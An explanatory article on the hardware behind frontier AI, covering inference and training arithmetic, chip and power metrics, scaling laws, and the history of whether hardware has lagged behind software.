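# Computing hardware for frontier AI: why so much is needed, and whether it can keep pace with software

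## What the hardware does and how it is measured

The computing hardware behind frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time, consists of specialised processors, the fast memory attached to them, and the buildings that power and cool both. Its fastest-growing use is in language models, which read and write text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI. The data centres housing those chips had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at peak demand.

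People often say that hardware lags behind software, but they mean different things by it, which makes the claim hard to test. It is also hard to test without knowing what the chips spend their time doing.

### From question to answer

When someone in New York asks a question to a chatbot running in Texas, nearly all the wait comes from the computation, not the distance. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the signal's trip at about 12.5 milliseconds, while a 1,000-word reply takes about 10 seconds to produce.

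Software first splits the question into tokens, each often a short word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model also consists of numbers, called parameters or weights. Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses this model as a worked example of the arithmetic.

To process a token, the chip multiplies each active parameter by a number derived from the text and adds the result to a running total. Each of these two operations is one FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the number of active ones. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 100 billion FLOP for a token and 100 trillion for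 a thousand tokens. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, by Nikita Ostrovsky, gives a similar figure of about 100 trillion for a chatbot's response. Comparing each token with the ones before it takes further arithmetic, which grows with the length of the text.

Before a chip can multiply by the model's parameters, it has to read them from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. At half a byte each, Kimi's trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take seven of them just to store the model. Operators therefore spread a large model over many chips wired closely together. Epoch AI's example uses a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, which together can read 576 terabytes from memory each second. At that speed, reading the whole model once takes a little under a millisecond.

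How often the rack must do so depends on whether it is processing the prompt or generating the answer. It can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so they need only one pass through the parameters. It saves intermediate results in the KV cache so that it need not recompute them later. It generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before, and each step requires another pass through the parameters and the cache.

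If 200 people each send a prompt of 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, Epoch AI's idealised formulas imply that reading the prompts takes the rack about 200 milliseconds of arithmetic and only about one millisecond of moving data. Writing the replies takes at most 100 milliseconds of arithmetic but nearly a second of moving data. Serving the 200 together already saves time because they share each pass through the parameters, whereas one person alone would tie up the memory for almost as long.

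Software then turns the tokens back into text and sends it to New York. Running a finished model to produce output is called inference.

Training is the computation that sets the model's parameters. The model processes an enormous body of text, and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. That is about a trillion times the 10^14 FLOP needed for a chatbot reply. Epoch AI estimated that a 2024 iPad Pro would take roughly 400,000 years to train Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released in July 2025, even if the model fit in the tablet's memory, which it would not.

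Agents have changed inference by making inputs longer. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, calling tools such as a code editor and rereading its earlier work. Epoch AI represents an ordinary request as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. For agents, it uses 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens and the same 1,000 output tokens. Longer inputs require a larger cache, which the chips must hold and reread for every token they generate.

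### Counting chips

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many of these multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known kinds. Makers rate a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). FLOP alone measures an amount of work, such as the computation in a training run.

A chip's speed rating depends on the number format and on whether it assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip part of the arithmetic when enough of the parameters are zero. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity. Without it the speed is half as high, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from a chip research firm, gives 1,979 trillion. An 8-bit number is less precise than a 16-bit one, but halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a rating is of little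 use unless the format is given.

AI chips differ in performance, so analysts usually convert chip counts to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, without sparsity, by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

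The measure counts only arithmetic, but reading from memory can take most of the time when a model writes text. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, and in the time it takes to read one byte it can do about 590 operations. Writing a token for a single user takes two operations per parameter, and an 8-bit parameter takes up one byte. With one user, the arithmetic circuits would therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, and making them faster would not speed up the writing.

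Nvidia's next chip, the H200, shows how much this can distort a comparison. According to Nvidia, it has the same arithmetic speed and 700-watt maximum power as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it about 1.4 times as fast. Four H200s could store Kimi's parameters, which would take seven H100s. In a preliminary test by Nvidia, the H200 ran Llama 2 70B, an older open model, 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Some of that gain came from the larger memory, which let the H200 handle 32 requests at a time instead of eight. Manufacturers' benchmarks tend to favor their newer products, but the H200's specifications also suggest that it should be faster.

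The same distortion affects world totals. Jason Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li (2026) then applied it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so a count of H100-equivalents alone would have missed a good part of the growth.

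Capacity depends on the job, whichever index is used. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second of Kimi's output if every request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the same chips would generate 500 million, one fortieth as many. These estimates allow for chips running below their rated speeds. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed. The memory figure also reflects the time the chips spent passing data to one another.

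### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts, and energy is the total it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so in a day it uses 24,000 watt-hours, or 24 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 29 kilowatt-hours for an average American household. A million such chips draw a gigawatt. Running at full load all year, they would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, roughly as much electricity as Seattle uses in a year.

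The chips use only part of the power that a data centre needs. A data centre is a group of buildings full of computers, and in one built for AI the computers stand in racks a little over two metres tall. A rack of 72 chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times what is common in other data centres, and needs liquid cooling because fans cannot remove that much heat. Epoch AI estimates that the servers' other parts, the network and the cooling bring the total to about twice the chips' rated power. The million chips therefore need about two gigawatts, at one site or across several.

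Published power figures may cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole facility, which by Epoch AI's estimate needs 20 to 50% more power than the computing equipment in it. They tend to give capacity, the most power a site can draw. Average use is typically 60 to 80% of that, because machines are sometimes idle or under maintenance. Developers announce data centres in gigawatts and governments report national consumption in terawatt-hours, so comparing the two requires an assumption about average use. At 70% of capacity, the two-gigawatt site would use about 12 terawatt-hours a year.

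### Three meanings of "keeping pace"

People who say that hardware cannot keep up with software may be answering any of three questions. The answers may well differ, and evidence on one question is often wrongly presented as evidence on another.

**Do good programs exist before machines that can run them?** The answer would be yes if someone had worked out a sound method and then had to wait years for a computer able to use it. For a finished frontier model, the answer is almost always no, because its parameters don't exist until some set of machines has performed the 10^26 operations of training, and machines that can do that can also run the model. The owner may still lack the hardware to run it for everyone who wants it. There may also be promising methods that nobody has yet had the computing power to try, but that is much harder to establish.

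**Does software use up hardware gains as fast as they come?** It could, even if hardware were always available to run new programs. Leading AI chips do roughly 40% more computation per watt each year, according to Epoch AI, but the industry's total electricity use still rises because companies install new chips faster than efficiency improves. Ostrovsky describes something similar in the models. Training and running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, but developers use up the savings by building much larger models, whose abilities attract more customers. This is hardly a failure of the hardware, because the gains have gone into better models and more users, and anyone content with last year's abilities can get them for less.

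**Can the supply of chips and electricity grow as fast as the demand from AI software?** In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens, for a model of fixed size, was growing about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed had been growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and, by a separate estimate, across all providers. If both trends held, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year, and demand would use up even a fivefold surplus of capacity in about 18 months. Li's later figure of 4.6-fold growth for agents narrows the gap but does not close it.

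The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and a token from a small model takes far less computation to produce than one from Kimi. Demand also depends on price. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would make the best models more expensive and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Token counts would then miss the tokens that people would have bought at the old price.

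## Has hardware lagged behind software in the past?

In the history of computing, powerful machines that nobody knew how to program well have been at least as common as good programs that no machine could run. Neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI, are the main example of a method held back by hardware, though faster machines alone were not enough to make them work.

### Programs that came before their machines

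In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a step-by-step method for computing the Bernoulli numbers on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. In theory, the machine could have carried out any calculation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes the failure to build it partly to the difficulty of making precise enough parts. Suitable technology arrived only around the Second World War, and by then computer builders had to rediscover many of Babbage's ideas. Precision was probably not the only obstacle, because in 1991 the Science Museum in London finished a simpler Babbage machine, Difference Engine No. 2, with parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made.

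Around 1948 Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne worked out a chess program on paper. Turing started to code it for an early Manchester computer but never finished. In 1952 he ran it by hand in a game, taking about half an hour per move, and it lost. The program was also weak. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, beat a reconstruction of it in 16 moves in 2012.

Computers reached Kasparov's level only in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue used 256 special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, credits the progress from Turing and Champernowne's work to Deep Blue to a few good ideas and especially to machines that could explore ten million times as many sequences of moves. Turing and Champernowne had the beginnings of a method that would work well with enough computing, but not a champion-level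 program that lacked only the hardware to run it.

The same is true of neural networks. Backpropagation, the standard way to adjust their parameters during training, calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error. Hooker traces it to 1963, but a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a network of about 10,000 parameters to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. Training took three days on a Sun-4 workstation, and the network then misread about 5% of the digits in a test. Banks later used LeCun's digit readers to process cheques, so the hardware of the time was good enough for a task of that size.

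Bigger networks needed more computing power. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford trained a network with 100 million parameters on a GPU, then mainly a chip for video games. Training took about a day, compared with several weeks on an ordinary dual-core processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, to recognise objects in photographs. Training on 1.2 million labelled pictures took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its training took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. At roughly a million FLOP a second, LeCun's workstation would have needed more than 10,000 years to do the same.

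The kind of hardware mattered as well as the speed. A CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer, is good at long chains of varied instructions, but its narrow channel to memory slows it down when multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Researchers argued in the early 1980s for parallel machines, which do many calculations at once, and several groups built them. According to Hooker, most of these machines suited the logic-based AI of the time better than neural networks, and without a consumer market the later ones cost too much to keep improving. Video games eventually provided that market for parallel hardware, in the form of graphics processors (GPUs). In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same job with a few machines with GPUs.

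Hardware explains only part of the 26-year gap between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet. AlexNet was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's team first presented in 2009. It also relied on newer training techniques, such as randomly switching off parts of the network so that it would not just memorise its examples. A lack of software had also limited the use of GPUs. Before Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools in 2007, programmers usually had to express general calculations as graphics operations to run them on a GPU.

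### Machines that outran their programmers

In the 1960s the usual complaint was that software could not keep up with hardware. In October 1968 NATO's Science Committee brought more than fifty computer specialists to Garmisch, Germany, to discuss the problem. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the report on the meeting, describes a debate about a "software crisis" or "software gap". The standard example was OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new line of computers. One participant reported that IBM had spent more than $50 million a year preparing it and that the work took at least 5,000 person-years. Another called the result disappointing. Stanley Gill, a British computer scientist, said that recent advances in hardware and commercial pressure had stretched a young technology beyond its limits.

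Others at the meeting thought this was exaggerated. John Buxton said that 99% of computers worked tolerably well, and Kenneth Kolence pointed out that there was no crisis in payroll or sorting programs. The trouble was with large, new kinds of system.

Haigh (2010) argues in *Crisis, What Crisis?* that historians have made too much of the Garmisch conference. In the conference report, the phrase "software crisis" appears only in the editors' text, never in the remarks they quote. Nearly all the participants worked in research or on systems software such as operating systems, and the people who managed business computing weren't there. The conference is therefore decent evidence that the most ambitious software had fallen behind the machines, but it is weak evidence about other software.

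Haigh credits the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra with spreading the phrase in the 1970s. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) described both kinds of lag within a single career. In the 1950s, machines were so slow and had so little memory that programmers spent their time on tricks to fit calculations in. Many expected better machines to make programming easy. But as machines became more than a thousand times as powerful, people's ambitions for them grew in proportion, and programming became far harder.

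Dijkstra also criticized the hardware designers. He complained in the lecture that the machines of the mid-1960s were so awkward to program that they had set computing science back by at least ten years. A computer can be fast and still be a bad fit for the software people want to write, as CPUs were for neural networks.

Software fell behind again in the 2000s. For decades, programs had sped up without being rewritten, because each new processor ran instructions faster than the last. The National Research Council (2011), part of the US National Academies, dated the end of this trend to 2004. Chips had become too hot to run any faster, so manufacturers started putting several processors, or cores, on each one.

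A program written as a single sequence of steps uses only one core. To use the others, a programmer has to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time, and some work can't be divided. If a tenth of a program's running time consists of steps that must happen in order, adding cores can make it at most ten times as fast. The council's report, *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), warned that the new chips could succeed only if somebody developed software to exploit them. Developing that software took a long time. In the standard version of Python, one of the most popular programming languages, a single process could run Python code on only one core at a time until an experimental version lifted the restriction in October 2024.

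GPUs also needed parallel software, but neural network computations are unusually easy to divide up. The shift to parallel hardware therefore helped AI, even though much ordinary software failed to keep up.

### Wirth's law

Programs can also use up hardware gains without doing much more for their users. Niklaus Wirth, a computer scientist who designed several programming languages, made this complaint famous. *A Plea for Lean Software* (Wirth, 1995) quotes the rule: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." It is now known as Wirth's law, although the article credits it to a colleague named Reiser.

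Around 1970, Wirth wrote, a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995 program editors needed 100 times as much, though they still did the same basic job of inserting, deleting and moving text. Wirth blamed vendors who added nearly every feature customers asked for, and deadlines that left no time to simplify a design. Faster hardware hid the resulting inefficiency. His counterexample was Oberon, an operating system that he and Jürg Gutknecht had written in under three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes.

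Taken literally, the law means that the same task takes longer on each new generation of computers. Wirth gave only program sizes, not timings, and presented the rule as a half-joke that nobody could prove or refute. The figures in the article don't really fit it either, since the editors had grown 100-fold while hardware, by Wirth's estimate, had become a thousand times faster. It is much easier to believe a weaker version, that software uses up a large part of what hardware provides. Some of that use is worthwhile, since windows and icons made computers usable for people who would never have learned to type commands.

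Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, showed how much speed a convenient program can leave unused. They multiplied two large tables of numbers, each 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns, on an 18-core Intel machine. A simple Python program took about seven hours and their best version less than half a second. Hennessy (2020) broke the gain down in a lecture:

- Rewriting the program in C, a language closer to the machine's own instructions, made it about 50 times as fast.
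- Dividing the work among the cores gave another factor of 7.
- Reordering it so that data stayed in the fast memory near the processor gave a factor of 20.
- Using instructions that handle several numbers at once gave a factor of 9.

Together, these changes give a speedup of 63,000 times. Most programs shouldn't be expected to gain anything similar. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), by developers of a faster version of Python, called this a problem for which Python is completely unsuited, so the results are bound to be exaggerated. Python programmers who need to multiply large tables normally call a library that has already been tuned. AI companies do too, and Epoch AI's test runs reached 65% of the rated arithmetic speed, so further tuning could make this step only about 1.5 times faster.

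### Measuring hardware and software separately

Anecdotes cannot show whether hardware or software has improved faster, because better programs and better machines usually arrive together. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the two effects in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* by running new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one.

Their programs solve SAT, the problem of finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, among other things. The researchers took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and gave each of them 200 problems with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The old computer was a Pentium III from 1999 and the new one had Intel Xeon processors bought in 2019. On average, each solver managed this many problems:

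| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvers from 1996–2003** | 53 | 80 |
| **Solvers from 2016–2019** | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The best single solvers solved 106 problems against 93. The two teams tied at 124 when a problem counts as solved if at least one of a team's three solvers solved it. Fichte and colleagues called the result a slight advantage for software with no clear winner.

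New hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together (bottom right of the table) added 138. Some of the newer solvers seem to depend on modern machines. The winner of the 2019 solver competition solved only 77 problems on the Pentium, fewer than the best old solver solved on the Xeon. At least in this field, there is no single way to divide the progress between hardware and software.

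The experiment covers one type of problem, and its conditions restricted the new computer in particular. Each solver ran on a single core with 512 megabytes of memory, because computers of the earlier period had no more than that. If the 2019 computer had used all its cores and memory, hardware might have come out ahead.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) looked at a much wider range of problems. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, they collected 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted how many steps each method needs in the worst case and compared the algorithms' rate of improvement with that of processors between 1978 and 2017.

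About half the algorithm families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone had found a practical method for a problem that had been impossible to solve in reasonable time at any useful size. Algorithms outpaced hardware more often on larger problems. They improved faster than hardware in 18% of families for problems with a thousand items, 30% for a million items, and 43% for a billion.

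Size matters this much because better algorithms usually make the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. Suppose a simple method compares every item with every other one, which takes about n² steps for n items, and a better method takes n times the logarithm of n. The better method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 33 million times fewer for a billion. A faster processor speeds up both methods by the same factor, however many items there are.

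So for most of these problems, at the sizes Sherry and Thompson tested, hardware improved faster than software. But their method has a large gap for anyone interested in AI, because they included only algorithms that are guaranteed to find the exact answer, which excludes neural networks.

Better hardware may also have contributed to better algorithms. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that people may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but be unable to try most of them until computers improve. If so, a shortage of hardware would show up as slow progress in software rather than as finished programs waiting for computers that can run them.

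### Was AI waiting for computers?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that hardware had lagged behind software in AI. He estimated that robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and movement as well as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take around 100 million MIPS. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

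Computers became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Early AI laboratories had some of the largest machines in the world. Later ones had less money and more people to share it, so they bought cheaper machines as prices fell. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs that read printed text improved as computers became more powerful. Good ones appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and ones that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared after computers passed 100 MIPS.

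John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, disagreed. He held that existing computers were already powerful enough and that AI lacked theory. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that the necessary breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Hanson challenged the argument that progress depends on the computer a typical researcher has. If it did, he argued, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest should speed up progress. Giving supercomputers to a few researchers roughly resembles how the leading AI companies now work.

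Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. An H100 performs about 20 times as many operations a second as his estimate for a brain, though the operations are simpler and the chip is not a home computer. His estimate of how much computing AI would need was much too low, at least for the methods that have worked. A machine running at 100 million MIPS would take about 30,000 years to perform the 10^26 operations of a recent frontier training run. Moravec did foresee that developers would train programs on central machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones that run them, but even those machines would need about 30 years for that training run.

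In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), draws a broader conclusion from the same history. He argues that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to build human knowledge of the task into their programs. This helped at first. But computing kept getting cheaper, and each time, general methods that could use more of it, by searching through possibilities or by learning from data, ended up working better. Sutton thinks researchers missed this because they planned as if computing power would stay the same, when much more would become available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

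Sutton chose the four successes in his essay, and he does not count the general methods that failed despite plenty of computing. Software also mattered, because researchers still had to find methods that could use the extra computing, which took about 20 years longer in Go than in chess. McCarthy was right that AI was short of ideas, although he was wrong that existing computers were enough.

Hooker adds that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives, and calls this winning the hardware lottery. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades before they won it. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles, may be losing it now. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, so researchers find them expensive to test at scale.

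It is hard to know how often hardware has held back good ideas because, as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can rerun history with different chips. We know neural networks were worth waiting for because the hardware eventually came. Capsule networks might also be a good idea waiting for hardware, or they might just be a worse idea. Methods that people gave up on for lack of a suitable machine have mostly left no record.

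Researchers also have some control over the outcome of the hardware lottery. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware still in development, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the lottery speeds up progress on methods that fit current chips, because everyone focuses on what works right away. But this may let transformers, the design behind most language models, crowd out alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token.

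The cases suggest that some methods work well only with a great deal of computing, and that people can understand such a method decades before they have enough computing power to use it properly. Neural networks are the best example. The cases don't support the broader claim that hardware generally lags behind software. There is wider support, from Dijkstra's programmers to Wirth's text editors, for the claim that software uses up whatever hardware provides.

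How long a method waits for adequate hardware depends on funding as well as engineering. AI programs ran at one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for thirty years, although far more powerful machines were on sale. Chess programs were an exception because computer companies lent their best hardware for the publicity. A field that lacks computing power because it lacks funds can catch up once someone pays, as long as there are enough chips to buy.

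## Why training a frontier model takes so much computing

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model learns from, and for frontier models both numbers are in the billions or trillions. Developers often get the best results by increasing the two together, so a model with ten times as many parameters can need a hundred times as much computation.

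### Six operations per parameter per token

Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model reads some text and predicts each next token. As in inference, this takes a multiplication and an addition per active parameter for each token. Software then runs a backward pass, using backpropagation to trace the prediction errors back through the model's layers.

The backward pass involves two calculations at every layer. One finds how the layer's own parameters should change. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, because the layer before it needs that result to work out its own changes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each of these calculations takes as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token:

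training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) traces this kind of estimate to a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. The estimate leaves out some work, mainly comparing tokens with one another, which is a small part of the total unless the passages are very long. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

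Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts don't affect the prediction or its error, so neither the forward nor the backward pass needs any arithmetic for them. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) puts the computation for training it on 17 trillion tokens at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would make that figure 31 times too high.

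### Scaling laws

The rule gives how much computation a run needs but not the best way to divide it between parameters and tokens. Kaplan's team trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grew. Ten times the computation cut the loss by only about 11%, but because the improvement was predictable, developers had the confidence to pay for much larger runs.

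The team also concluded that developers should use most of any extra computation to train bigger models. A developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about five times as large and train it on only about twice as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on most tests, although Gopher had four times as many parameters and took about as much computation to train.

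At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP, which is why a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much computing. A trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Developers now often go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run for every user. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models also seem to do best with more text. In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov interprets published experiments as favouring about 240 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses a thirtieth of its parameters at a time.

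Good text is getting harder to find in the quantities needed for training. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were unique, so some of the data was repeated. The model went through the computer code an average of 2.3 times.

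### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, developers have also devoted a lot of computing to reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a program or another model scores the attempt. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

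For Beam, Reflection ran its main round of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. That comes to about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining took. The model has to generate each attempt one token at a time, so at least four-fifths of the chips produced attempts and the rest did the training.

A FLOP count understates how much chip time this takes, because chips that are writing text spend much of their time reading memory. The training part also took more computing than usual. To save memory, Reflection repeated the forward pass during the backward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter from six to about eight. Beam's test results kept improving as Reflection added computing, with no sign of levelling off, so developers have a reason to use even more.

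### How long a run takes

No run gets the full rated speed out of its chips. The share it does get is called utilisation, and Beam's pretraining has enough published figures to work it out:

- The work was 6 × 23.4 billion active parameters × 23.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The run occupied 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days, which is 3.2 million chip-hours.
- Dividing the work by the time gives about 290 trillion FLOP/s per chip.
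- Reflection takes the chip's peak as 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so the run achieved about 13% of it.

Reflection itself reports 21% during steady running and 18% on average. The 13% figure covers all 21.9 days, so it probably includes more of the time lost to interruptions.

All these figures are lower than those for older models. Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Part of the difference comes from Beam's design, which has 256 experts in most layers and uses eight per token. Each expert processes only a fraction of the text, so the chips do less arithmetic for every parameter they read. They also have to send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average utilisation of 35.7% for small models with a single expert and 22.0% for ones with 32. The design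 is still worthwhile, because using all 501 billion of Beam's parameters for every token would take 21 times as much arithmetic.

The same calculation works in reverse to estimate how long a planned run would take. For example, a developer might want to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. Each chip can do about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so at 35% utilisation the cluster would do 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The run would take about 14 million seconds, or 165 days. At Beam's 13% it would take well over a year, which is why developers put so much engineering effort into raising utilisation.

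### The growth of training runs

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year (range: four- to sixfold) since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, it doubles about every five months.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now has the largest training run with a published estimate. The New York Times put the run at nearly 10^27 calculations, and Parekh (2026) repeats that figure in *AI: AI Loops 101*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The table compares it with earlier models. The GPT-3 figure comes from the rule above, and the next three are Epoch AI's estimates.

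| Model | Released | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | nearly 10^27 |

From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the computing used in the largest known training run grew almost exactly fivefold a year. Since then it has only about doubled, while the trend would have meant a twelvefold increase. Either growth has slowed or the biggest runs are no longer public, and it is hard to tell which. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in a filing quoted by Willison (2026) that it was training Grok 5 in May 2026, but the quoted passage doesn't give the size of the run. Nesov guesses that the largest pretraining runs of 2026 use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would still be well below the trend.

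The estimates are rough. The one for Grok 4 is based on vague public statements by xAI, as Epoch AI acknowledges. When a developer publishes nothing useful, its researchers sometimes infer the computation from a model's test scores. Epoch AI tried this method on models whose training computation was known and found that its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

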